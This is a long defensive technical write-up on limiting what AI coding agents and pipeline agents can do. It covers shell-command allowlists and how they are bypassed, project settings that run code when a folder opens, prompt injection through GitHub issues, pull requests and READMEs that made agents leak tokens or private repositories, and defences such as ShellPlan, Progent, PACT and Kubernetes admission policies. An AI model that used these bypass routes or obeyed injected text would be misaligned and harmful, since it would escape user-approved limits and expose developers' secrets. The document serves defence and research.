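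GitHub is also testing a network firewall for runners, which is meant to limit the harm once malicious code is running. For now it only records outgoing connections, but it will later be able to block them. It would have been little use against Gheist, whose workflow wrote the secrets to its own log. The attacker then downloaded the log through GitHub's ordinary interface, so there was no suspicious connection to record.

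The other measure, available in npm since May 2026, lets maintainers require a person to approve each new release with a second proof of identity. A pipeline can then prepare a release but can't publish it alone. If PyPI had required this for elementary-data, the attacker's release would have waited for a maintainer's approval. The measure is optional, however, and it removes some of the convenience that led maintainers to automate their releases.

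## AI agents: shell commands, project settings and automated workflows

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to build and test it. It may work on a developer's computer or inside a build pipeline. Apart from editing, it does much of its work through one tool. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code has a single tool for running any terminal command. An allowlist that includes this tool therefore includes p, the action in the earlier argument that accepts any program.

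Vendors try to regain control by checking the text of each command against a second set of lists. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: a denylist blocks some commands, an allowlist lets others run without interruption, and the rest go to the user or, in some products, to another language model for a decision.

Products differ in how they combine the lists. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A company that denies every command of a cloud provider's tool therefore can't make an exception for a harmless one. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar approach for Codex, which applies the most restrictive matching rule. In Visual Studio Code, however, marking a command "false" only means that the user must approve it. A team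 that copied a denylist from another product into its settings could stop blocking those commands without noticing.

Claude Code itself enforces these rules, so unlike written instructions to the model, they hold whatever the model decides to do. According to Soldani (2026) in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the most persistent category error in current practice is the belief that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent.

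### What a saved approval covers

When an agent needs approval to run a command, the user can usually approve it once or choose not to be asked again. The second choice saves a rule, which often covers more than the command on the screen. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needs approval to run a project's tests, and the "don't ask again" option covers the test command followed by any text. Claude Code then applies the rule in every later session in that repository. Codex sometimes proposes a rule that covers every command that starts with the same words, and OpenAI tells users to review the proposal carefully.

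A user who allows a program has probably considered its name, but its options also determine what it does. Li (2026) found in *ParseGap* that several utilities whose main purpose is to display, search or sort text also have options that write files or start other programs. A rule that allows such a utility with any options allows those effects too. If an option can start any program the requester names, the rule also allows programs that the user left off the list.

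Vendors have dealt with some of these options individually. In Claude Code, a general rule for a file-searching program doesn't cover the options that delete files or run commands. It also asks before running certain read-only commands that contain a wildcard, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that the program treats as an option. These precautions work only for programs whose options the vendor has studied.

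Some programs exist only to start other programs. Environment runners, for example, run a command with the right versions of a developer's tools. A rule that allows a runner with any argument allows any command that comes after it, so Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

Deny rules are unreliable because there are usually many ways to get the same result as a blocked command. Chen and Lin tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them let through some of what they were meant to block. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft calls its automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

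### Tests and builds run the project's code

Even a rule that permits one exact command, with no wildcard, can let an agent run any program if that command runs the project's tests. The package manager npm and the Python testing tool pytest are both designed to execute code from the project's files, and a coding agent normally has permission to edit those files. Although `run_tests` takes no argument, the whole project folder is in effect its argument, so an agent permitted only `edit_file` and `run_tests` can write any program and then run it.

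The saved approval also remains in effect after the code changes, much like approval of a version tag that someone can move. A developer who approved the test command in March approved the tests that existed then, but the same rule will run whatever is in the folder in June.

An agent has to run tests to find out whether its changes work, but allowing it to do so weakens the other rules. A rule in Claude Code that forbids reading a particular file applies to Claude's own file tools and to file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. A test could therefore read a password file that the agent is forbidden to open. Even ShellPlan, a stricter command gate that Li designed, excludes npm and pytest from its guarantee about effects.

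### Comparing a checker's verdict with what happens

Li measured how well the gates work in eight coding agents (Cline, Codex, Continue, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Qwen Code and Roo Code), all in versions current in November 2026. In each agent, a checker decides whether a command may run, and the agent then passes the original text to a shell. The checker and the shell both interpret the text, but approval depends only on the checker's interpretation.

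For each test command, Li recorded whether the vendor's unmodified checker allowed it. Li then ran the same command in Bash, a common shell, inside an isolated container with no network, and recorded which programs it started and which files it changed. A reference policy defined the prohibited effects. Its read-only version prohibited any lasting change to a file and any program that wasn't on the allowlist. Li counted a violation when the checker had allowed a command with a prohibited effect. Li excluded commands that had no prohibited effect when run, so that a checker got no credit for refusing a malformed attack.

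Li sorted the violations by where approval and execution came apart:

- **Parse:** the checker and the shell disagree about where one command ends and another begins, or about which words belong to it.
- **Utility:** they agree about the command, but a permitted program does more than its name suggests, because of its options, its settings or where its output goes.
- **Confinement:** approving the command changes the sandbox it runs in, so that it has an effect the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented.

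A parse failure is an ordinary, fixable bug. Li traced one to an open-source component that two of the products share. The component merged two commands into one, so the checkers never applied their deny rules to the second.

Utility failures can occur even if the parser is perfect. Li wrote a set of cases based on the utilities' manual pages, and 55 of them had prohibited effects. Continue's checker allowed 9 of the 55, Mistral Vibe's allowed 20, and the other six each allowed between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe's checker missed more than a third of the cases even though its developers had written special protections for 15 individual programs.

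A checker that prompts the user more often isn't necessarily safer. Li also gave the checkers 161 harmless read-only commands. Codex's checker declined to approve 37 of them automatically, the most of any product, yet it allowed 39 of the 55 harmful cases. Continue's declined only 18 and allowed far fewer harmful cases. A checker can flag unusual syntax, which many harmless commands contain, and still approve a plainly written command that includes a dangerous option.

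Li found the confinement problem in Codex, which can run commands in a sandbox that prevents changes to files. None of the 55 cases made a lasting change in that sandbox. When Li added allow rules for common inspection utilities, 39 of the cases matched one. Codex ran matching commands without the sandbox, even though the user had selected read-only mode.

Li classes this as a defect, but OpenAI's documentation defines "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without prompting. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company uses such rules itself so that its engineers' routine commands run without delay. The behaviour may well be intended, but it is easy to misunderstand. Someone who adds an allow rule to avoid repeated prompts may not realise that it also removes the sandbox's protection. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code keeps approval and sandboxing separate, so an enabled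 sandbox still restricts terminal commands when the user has turned off every approval prompt.

### From a wrong verdict to a real effect

A checker's mistake matters only if the agent proposes the command that the checker misjudges, so Li ran all eight products with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Prohibited effects occurred in all 16 combinations. In 14, the product was running with rules meant to restrict it. The other two involved Continue, which by default allows shell commands when nobody is present.

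With restrictive rules in force, the prohibited effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the OpenAI model and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek's. The gates explain little of the difference, because DeepSeek's model issued no shell command in 9 of the 12 trials where it produced no prohibited effect (including trials without restrictive rules).

Li's prompts asked for the commands directly, so the trials show what the products allow, not how often an attacker would succeed. In a smaller test that was closer to a real attack, Li placed the instructions in the README, the file that introduces a project, and used OpenCode and Roo Code. The intended effect occurred in 12 of 18 trials. The study excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Claude Code isn't among the eight products tested, so these rates don't apply to it.

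Li reported the newly discovered defects privately on 22 November 2026 and gave the vendors 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. Roo Code and Continue may never get fixes, because their maintainers had already archived both projects.

Such problems were common before Li's study. Li counted 171 public security advisories about ways to bypass shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 113 concerned one open-source agent, OpenClaw. An advisory usually means that someone found a flaw and the project acknowledged it, whether or not it harmed anyone, so a high count can reflect careful reporting as well as weak software.

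### Settings that run when a project opens

A program can also start without the model proposing a command. Many coding agents load settings from the project folder so that a team can share the same configuration. In Claude Code, these settings can define hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as one that formats each file after an edit. Another file can list tool servers and the command that starts each one. These servers are programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol.

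Both files are arguments that carry code, even though the developer only opens a project. Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) points out that developers treat such files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as source code. The two researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported three flaws in how Claude Code handled these settings, and Anthropic fixed all three before publication.

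In the first, a project could contain hooks that ran as soon as the user accepted a general question about trusting the folder. The question mentioned running files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt, but none appeared. The hooks ran with the developer's access to the machine. Donenfeld and Vanunu reported this in July 2025, and Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August. The warning helps users make a better decision, but accepting it still gives the project's settings the same power.

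The second flaw let a project's own settings approve its tool servers, even though Claude Code was asking the user for that approval. The servers' commands then ran before the user had time to read the prompt. Since September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

The third involved an address instead of a program. A project could change where Claude Code sent its requests, which included the developer's API key for Anthropic's service. Claude Code sent the first requests before the user had agreed to trust the folder. A stolen key could expose files that the developer's whole team had stored with Anthropic. Claude Code was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Since December 2025, it has waited for the user to confirm before sending anything.

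The same kind of problem reappeared a year later in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a repository received from someone else run commands in them. Four of the flaws had no fix when the article appeared, and OpenAI published three advisories of its own about Codex on the same day. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) notes that in some of the agents the code ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. A list of permitted commands would not have helped, because the model had not proposed any command to check against it.

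Vendors now generally apply a project's settings only if the user trusts the project. Codex loads a project's command rules only if the user trusts its configuration. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes a restricted mode that turns off automated tasks, debugging and any settings that can execute the project's code in untrusted folders. The mode also turns off agents, so a developer can't use one to check whether the project is safe.

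This is a sound default, but it depends heavily on the user's answer to one prompt. The user has to answer when opening the project, often before reading any of the code, and people who see many such prompts tend to accept them. According to Microsoft, a single decision can cover both a folder and the tool servers it configures.

### Agents that strangers can start

In a pipeline, nobody is present to answer a trust prompt or approve a command. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of pipeline agents: those that sort and label new issues, those that review proposed changes, those that run inside a build with shell access and often the build's secrets, and those that write code. Projects commonly give all four kinds a GitHub token. Anyone with a GitHub account can trigger many of these agents, for example by opening an issue.

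A stranger who opens a GitHub issue writes the text that the agent reads. People see a formatted version on GitHub's website, but most agents receive the source text, which can include passages the website doesn't display. A maintainer who checks an issue before letting an agent work on it may therefore miss text that the agent will read.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 reusable workflow components that use AI and describes two ways this text can cause harm. In the first, a stranger's text enters the agent's prompt and the agent uses its own tools to do what the text asks. In the second, the agent only produces an answer, such as a summary or a suggested label, and a later step in the workflow puts that answer into a script. The same mistake compromised elementary-data, but here the comment passes through a language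 model before reaching the shell. Removing all of the agent's tools prevents the first kind of harm but not the second.

In Google's Gemini CLI, both a trust decision and an allowlist could fail in a pipeline. According to GitHub's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (April 2026), which has the maximum severity score of 10, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder whenever it ran without a user present. If a workflow reviewed outsiders' pull requests, settings in those pull requests could therefore run code in the pipeline.

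According to the same advisory, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed part of its tool allowlist when it ran in a mode that doesn't ask for confirmation. Even if a project had allowed an issue-sorting agent only one harmless shell command, the agent could run any command, and a stranger might be able to make it do so by filing an issue. The workflow's credentials determined what those commands could reach.

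Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1. Gemini CLI now requires an explicit decision to trust a folder even when no user is present, and applies the detailed allowlist in the mode that used to ignore it. Google warned that some existing workflows might fail silently because they had depended on commands their own allowlists never permitted. Google's ready-made GitHub component fetches the newest version of Gemini CLI by default, so most of its users didn't have to update, but projects that had specified an older version did.

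The fix makes the allowlist work as written, but the allowlist is still a list of command names and has the weaknesses that Li measured. Anyone who allows "a few safe commands" in a project has to know what those commands' options can do.

### Configurations for agents in pipelines

Small differences in configuration can decide whether an injected instruction succeeds. *GitInject* (2026) reports tests of several agents in realistic workflows. In one test, the text of a pull request caused a Codex-based reviewer to publish the workflow's GitHub token in a comment. The step that fetched the code had left the token in a file that the agent's sandbox allowed it to read. The same text failed against a reviewer based on Claude. A workflow based on Gemini wasn't exposed to the attack, because its fetching step didn't store the token.

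In another test, an issue written as a routine request led an agent based on Cline to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The agent used an ordinary command rather than a malicious program, and its token gave it more access than the task required.

*GitInject* suggests letting only a project's members and owners start the agent. This works well for an agent that writes code at a maintainer's request, but poorly for one that sorts issues, because most issues that need sorting come from people outside the project.

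For automated workflows, Google recommends using a strict allowlist and handling trusted and untrusted input separately. A workflow that reviews changes from known collaborators can declare the folder trusted. One that handles text from strangers should follow Google's hardening guidance before doing so.

Anthropic documents several settings that suit a pipeline, where nobody may be present to approve an action. One mode never prompts and refuses any action that would otherwise have needed approval. This is safer than a second mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. Administrators can disable the second mode for a whole organisation.

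Claude Code can also remove a tool from the model's context, so the model can't call it. An agent that only labels issues doesn't need a shell, and without one it has no command line for a stranger's text to influence. If its only tool accepts one of a dozen labels, the worst a hostile issue can do through that tool is get the wrong label. An agent that has to run an outsider's tests can't be restricted this way. For agents exposed to prompt injection, Microsoft recommends sandboxing their commands or running the whole editor in a container.

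## Limiting what an argument may say: schemas, templates and admission policies

An agent that only labels issues doesn't need a shell, but the operations assistant needs some way to change what runs on the cluster. The company can allow such changes but limit the argument by rejecting manifests that request more than the job needs. How much this helps depends on what the company checks.

### Form, values and meaning

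A check on form tests whether the text is a valid manifest, with fields the cluster recognises and the right type of value in each. A request for "many" copies of a service fails because that field takes a number. A check on values compares each setting with what the company allows, so a request for 500 copies can pass the first check and fail the second. A check on meaning would determine what the cluster, and every program it starts, will do. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect check of this kind for arbitrary programs, so the practical alternative is to permit only values whose consequences somebody has already worked out.

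Suppose the company replaces `apply_manifest` with `run_job(service, minutes, script)` and writes a schema for it. The service must be one of 20 names, the minutes must be a whole number from 1 to 60, and the script must be text. The schema will catch a misspelt service name, but it will accept any program as the script, because every program is text. Only the job's credentials and the time limit restrict what the program can do. Limiting the script to 1,000 characters would barely help, since a short script can fetch a longer one.

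Schemas can check values as well as form, using lists of permitted words, numerical ranges and text patterns. But tight limits on two fields don't make up for a third field that an interpreter will execute.

### A template with 1,000 possible requests

The company could instead offer `deploy(service, image, replicas)`. Its platform team writes the manifest once and leaves three blanks. The first takes one of 20 service names, the second one of five approved image digests, and the third a number of copies from 1 to 10:

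20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 possible requests

Counting `read_logs` and `restart`, the assistant's allowlist now permits 1,040 requests. The template's author decides everything else, including the service account, the mounted Secrets and the command that the container runs. Keeping the command out of the assistant's control matters most, because many images contain a shell, and an assistant that could set the command could run its own script inside an approved image.

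A reviewer can cover all 1,000 possible manifests by checking 100 pairs of service and image, because ten copies is the most demanding case for any service. If all the services share the same five images, the reviewer has only five programs to study, but has to consider each of them under every service's account. The canteen's menu program may be harmless under the canteen's account but a problem under billing's. Giving each service its own list of five prevents such mismatches and still allows 1,000 possible requests, but it means approving up to 100 images.

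That number is a count of requests, and there is still no limit on what the code inside the images can do. Because the digests are fixed, a reviewer can at least study that code beforehand, which was impossible with `apply_manifest`. However, an approved program may itself be an interpreter, such as a job runner that executes whatever scripts it finds in a shared queue. An approved image can also become outdated. If one of the five digests identifies last spring's release, the assistant can reintroduce a flaw that the developers have since fixed.

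The template also reduces the company's flexibility somewhat. If a setting that the template fixes needs changing at three in the morning, the company can add a fourth blank with its own short list of allowed values, or wake an engineer who still has `apply_manifest`.

These limits don't work if the assistant can send manifests to the cluster some other way, so only the program that fills in the template should hold the cluster credentials. A check inside the cluster is a useful second layer because it applies to every request, whichever tool sent it.

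### Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes comes with a ready-made set of such checks. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels for a pod's settings:

- **Privileged** has no restrictions, and suits system software that trusted administrators manage.
- **Baseline** blocks known ways around a container's usual limits. It forbids privileged containers, volumes that expose the node's own files, and use of the node's network.
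- **Restricted** adds to Baseline. Containers must run as an ordinary user and give up all of Linux's special privileges, apart from an optional one for using low-numbered network ports. Volumes must be of one of eight types.

If one container in a pod breaks a rule, the whole pod fails. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes a built-in controller that applies these levels to a namespace when pods are created. The cluster can therefore accept a Deployment with a forbidden setting, which fails only later, when another controller tries to create its pods.

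These are checks on values, and they mainly protect the node. They don't restrict the image or the command, so a pod can meet the strictest level whatever program it runs. They don't restrict the service account either, and Secrets are one of the eight permitted volume types, so a Restricted pod can still read the passwords in its namespace. The company has to write its own rules about those fields.

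### One admission rule, line by line

Administrators can write such rules as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, an object that the API server consults at the admission stage. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* introduces the feature with a harmless rule that limits the size of a Deployment. These are the lines that matter:

- `operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]` applies the rule both when somebody creates an object and when somebody changes one. Without "UPDATE", a user could create a small Deployment and enlarge it afterwards.
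- `resources: ["deployments"]` limits the rule to Deployments.
- `expression: "object.spec.replicas <= 5"` is the test. Here `object` is the manifest in the request and `spec.replicas` is the number of copies it requests, so a request for six fails.
- `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the API server reject the request if an error prevents it from evaluating the test. The alternative, `Ignore`, lets the request continue.

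The test is in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language whose evaluations always finish.

The policy has no effect until a second object, called a binding, applies it. The binding in this example covers namespaces with the label `environment: test` and specifies `Deny`. It could specify `Warn` or `Audit` instead, which report a violation but don't stop the request, so a reviewer who reads only the policy can't tell whether it blocks anything. A binding can also take the limit from a separate object, so the same policy can allow 3 copies in test namespaces and 100 everywhere else.

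Mistakes in a rule can be hard to notice. If its author writes `object.replicas` instead of `object.spec.replicas`, Kubernetes records a warning but applies the policy anyway. If the failure policy is `Fail`, the error would block every Deployment that the rule covers. If it is `Ignore`, all of them would pass, and the rule would appear to be working. Kubernetes doesn't check for such errors in custom types or in types that the rule matches with a wildcard.

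A longer example in the same guide is meant to stop a company's staging images from running in production. It skips images whose address doesn't include the company's domain, and any Deployment with the label `exempt: "true"`. The rule is a reasonable guard against mix-ups, but an attacker who writes the Deployment can bypass it by adding that label.

Admission policies can't protect themselves either, because Kubernetes exempts a few kinds of object from these checks, including the policies' bindings. The company has to use roles to control who may edit or remove the bindings.

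### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

Admission policies cover only requests to Kubernetes. But Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine, can evaluate any data in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Tenable's *The Dark Side of Domain-Specific Languages* explains that an application sends OPA the details of a request, OPA evaluates them against policies written in the Rego language, and the application enforces the result. Companies use OPA to authorise requests between services, check infrastructure files and control admission to Kubernetes clusters.

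An AI agent's tool calls are usually in JSON already, so the company could also put OPA between the assistant and its tools. A policy might allow a `deploy` call only if the service is one of the 20, the digest is one of the five and the number of copies is between 1 and 10. This policy would permit the same 1,000 requests as the template.

Cedar is a language used only for authorisation. Its policies permit or forbid a user to perform an action on a resource, with optional conditions. In the company's case, the user would be the assistant, the action would be `deploy`, the resource would be the billing service, and the limit on copies would be a condition. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) cite Cedar as an example of how policy languages have matured, but argue that existing ones don't suit AI agents, whose needs change with every task. That is a fair objection for a personal assistant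 that books a flight and then pays an invoice. But the operations assistant does much the same work every night, so a fixed policy in OPA or Cedar would probably serve it well.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi and colleagues built Progent for agents whose tasks vary. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a particular recipient. The rule also specifies whether a blocked call stops the agent, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message so the agent can try something else. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

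In the Progent paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. By then, the policy allows Slack messages only to the user's own account and has no rule that allows sending email. Progent blocks the email, and the agent then posts the summary.

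A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that works out whether a logical statement holds for every possible value, compares each proposal with the current policy. If C(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

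C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

which means that P′ permits no call that P refuses. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under a setting that the user chose in advance. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink.

The solver compares sets of calls without evaluating their effects. If a policy for `apply_manifest` changed from allowing any text to allowing only text of up to 1,000 characters, the solver would classify the change as a narrowing, although the assistant's authority might be unchanged. Progent's rules are therefore most useful for arguments that are simple values, such as a recipient.

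Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In a simpler defence, a model selected the tools for each task without checking their arguments. On AgentDojo, more attacks succeeded under this defence than under Progent, and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. This comparison is good evidence that arguments are worth checking.

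The main results measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies. They don't test the solver's guarantee, because the researchers had Progent accept every proposed expansion, as a careless user might. On AgentDojo, the first policy, without updates, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was more secure than accepting them all, and when a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little work to do. Even without Progent, attacks succeed less often against newer models than against GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

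*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates still depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses this problem only if whoever approves the expansions rejects the bad ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users can make mistakes in these approvals. They also exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes and attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

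### Fields that the rules missed

A rule that lists forbidden settings protects only against the settings its author thought of. Pods can define health checks, in which the kubelet regularly contacts a container to see whether it is working. A `host` field can direct those checks to a different address, which can make the kubelet another confused deputy. Kubernetes' *KEP-4940* (2024) explains that anyone allowed to create pods could use this field to make the kubelet send requests to sensitive machines or to the node itself, but could not see the replies.

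The field was old, but Baseline didn't block it until Kubernetes 1.34. The developers couldn't delete it because Kubernetes doesn't remove anything from its core interface. Namespaces still accept the field if their administrators have fixed the standards at an earlier version. Companies that enforce the standards with other software need the new rule there too. Open Policy Agent's (OPA's) *Host Probes and Lifecycle Hooks* provides one for Gatekeeper, which applies OPA policies to Kubernetes.

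A similar gap affected ImagePolicyWebhook, a Kubernetes plugin that lets a company restrict which images may run. Zhang (2023), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2727*, announced that users might be able to get around the restriction with ephemeral containers, which are temporary containers that engineers add to a running pod, usually to investigate a problem. The permitted action was changing the pod, and the argument was the name of a restricted image. The program in that image could then run in the pod. Kubernetes extended the check to ephemeral containers in June 2023, in updates to four versions.

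Whenever a format adds a new field for an image name or an address, someone has to update every rule of this kind. A template doesn't have this problem, because the assistant can fill in only the template's blanks.

### Policies that carry code

The policy is also an argument, which the policy engine interprets with its own credentials. Kyverno is a policy engine for Kubernetes, and its policies can look up information in the cluster while they evaluate a request. NVD's *CVE-2026-22039 Detail* explains that Kyverno made these lookups under its own service account and didn't restrict them to the policy's namespace. According to Nirmata (2026), a company that supports Kyverno, an administrator of a single namespace could create such policies by default.

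A namespace administrator could therefore use Kyverno, which the company had installed to limit manifests, to act outside their own namespace. They could write a policy that read settings in other namespaces, and Secrets too if Kyverno's account had access to them. The policy could also make changes, such as creating new policies for the whole cluster.

Kyverno's developers fixed this in versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 in January 2026 by checking the address in each lookup. The fix missed a second kind of lookup, which reads ConfigMaps and has its own field for the namespace. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41068 Detail*, Kyverno accepted any namespace in that field without checking it, so a namespace administrator could still read other teams' settings. Version 1.17.2 fixes this. Like people who write admission rules, the developers had to find every field with the same effect.

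OPA's policies can also be dangerous because Rego has built-in functions that make network requests, which are useful when a decision depends on data held elsewhere. Tenable's researchers showed that an attacker who can write to the storage from which OPA fetches its policies could add a malicious policy that obtains cloud credentials from the machine running OPA and sends them out. This was a demonstration, not a reported attack, and it exploited features that work as intended. Administrators can use OPA's capabilities file to limit which functions a policy may call and which hosts it may contact. Tenable, which sells a competing kind of scanner, also found that most common scanners missed most of these techniques.

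An admission policy written in CEL has access to less data, because its expressions receive only the object in the request, the object's previous version, any parameters and a few related values. A bad rule can still admit a manifest it should reject, or block every valid one.

### ShellPlan, a gate that runs what it checked

Even a sound policy fails if the interpreter parses the text differently from the checker, as Li found in the command gates of coding agents. Li's gate, ShellPlan, avoids this by removing the second parse.

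ShellPlan first translates the command into a plan, a structured description of each program, its arguments, and any files that supply its input or receive its output. It supports only part of the shell's language. If a command uses anything else, ShellPlan runs none of it and refers it to a person.

It then checks every program in the plan against the company's allowlist and against a specification of how that program may be used. Each specification lists the permitted options and how many file names may follow, so an option nobody has considered is refused by default. Li wrote specifications for 20 common utilities. The specifications matter as much as the single reading. An earlier prototype without them allowed 32 of the 55 harmful cases that Li built from the utilities' manual pages.

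Finally, ShellPlan has the operating system start each approved program directly, with exactly the arguments in the plan, so no shell receives the text. Approved programs remain subject to any sandbox already in use. Some arguments contain variables or wildcards whose values aren't known until just before the program runs, so ShellPlan fills them in itself and repeats the check. It refuses programs stored in the project folder, and before running Git it inspects the project's Git settings, since some of those can start other programs. If a policy lets commands write to the project, ShellPlan checks each destination again as it opens the file.

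In Li's tests, the final version of ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 active attack cases, meaning commands that had a prohibited effect when Li ran them in Bash. About two-thirds of these were automatically generated variations, and Li didn't remove duplicates between the six sets, so they represent far fewer than 4,174 distinct attack ideas. Two earlier rounds of auditing had found 14 security flaws in ShellPlan. In the third round, none of 21 new attacks succeeded, but Li found one remaining case in which ShellPlan could allow a write to Git's own files.

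ShellPlan didn't hold up ordinary commands unusually often. It referred 12 of Li's 161 harmless read-only commands to a person, while Mistral Vibe's checker referred 28.

Li also gave ten language models 19 tasks each, with nobody available to approve a command that ShellPlan had refused. In nine of the tasks the prompt led the agent towards a prohibited effect. Without a gate, that effect occurred in 62 of 90 runs, and with ShellPlan it never did. The other ten tasks were benign, and the agents completed 74 of 100 with ShellPlan and 93 of 100 without it. The losses were very uneven:

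| Models | Benign tasks | Completed without a gate | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | Standard development | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models | Requesting unsupported shell features | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Standard development | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Requesting unsupported shell features | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

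Li designed the tasks with unsupported features to make ShellPlan refuse, so the total of 74 makes it look more disruptive to everyday work than it is. Stronger models usually found another way to write the command. Li also tried a gate in which a language model judged each command. This gate preserved more benign work (87 of 100 tasks), but it let 6 of 90 attack runs succeed and took about six seconds per task, compared with about a thousandth of a second for ShellPlan.

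Results on recordings of real agents are more mixed. ShellPlan would have admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another. In the second collection, the agent began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. These folder changes and the lack of a utility for numbering a file's lines accounted for nearly 90% of the refusals, so a modest extension could make ShellPlan much more useful.

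### What ShellPlan's guarantee covers

Li proves two statements about ShellPlan. The first is that, given a command, it either starts nothing except a few fixed checks of its own, or directly starts only programs that have passed its checks, without passing any of the command's text to a shell.

The second concerns effects. If every program in the plan is one of the specified utilities, those utilities write only to destinations ShellPlan has approved, apart from temporary files for sorting and routine updates to Git's index. They also start no other programs unless the machine's own trusted configuration calls for it.

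This second statement rests on two assumptions. One is that an attacker controls at most the files in the project and the text that the agent reads. The rest of the machine must be trustworthy, including its installed programs, its settings and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits. The other assumption is that each utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of this by checking how the utilities interpret 1,213 options, and found nine mismatches in the first round and none in the final version. A new release of a utility could still change what an option does.

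The guarantee covers writing files and starting programs. Li left out attacks that use a permitted command to read files outside the project, and attacks that only slow the machine down. An agent behind ShellPlan might therefore be able to display a password file, and preventing that would require a sandbox or separate credentials.

The second statement leaves out npm, pytest and other programs that developers often use, such as the build tool make and the archiving tool tar. A company can permit them, but ShellPlan can't limit what they do once they start. When Li added pytest to the allowlist for the recorded sessions, ShellPlan admitted 398 commands, of which 44 had effects that the read-only policy prohibited. All 44 were test runs.

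## Limiting who may supply the argument: provenance, review and pinning

A company that can't limit what a permitted program does can still control who chooses the program. If only its own engineers can decide which scripts and images run, a stranger whose text ends up in a log can't choose one.

Ordinary access control identifies the sender of a request, but an AI agent may be sending a value that the user typed or one that it copied from a web page. Several recent defences therefore check a value's provenance, the record of where it came from and what influenced it, before an agent acts.

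### Roles for arguments and trust levels for sources

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a monitor that checks each argument just before an agent's tool call runs. PACT restricts which arguments may be determined by outside text, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles:

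- **Target:** where the action is directed, such as a recipient, a web address or a file path.
- **Command:** something to execute, such as a shell command or a query that changes data.
- **Credential:** a password or key.
- **Content:** the material that the action carries, such as the body of a message.
- **Selector:** a value that picks out an object, such as a search filter.
- **Control:** an option that changes how the tool behaves, such as permission to overwrite a file.

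Each value the agent handles has one of four trust levels. From highest to lowest, they are TRUSTED, for constants that the company's own software supplies; USER, for what the user typed; TOOL_OUTPUT, for results from internal tools; and EXTERNAL, for web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services.

The contract sets a minimum level for each argument. A target needs at least USER, a credential needs TRUSTED, and a command needs either USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool. Content may accept EXTERNAL, and selectors and controls get a cautious default that varies by tool.

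Agents constantly combine values, so PACT needs a rule for labelling the result. Each value's label has three parts: the set of sources that contributed to it, O, its trust level, τ, and a set of obligations that are still outstanding, B, such as a confirmation. Combining two values gives

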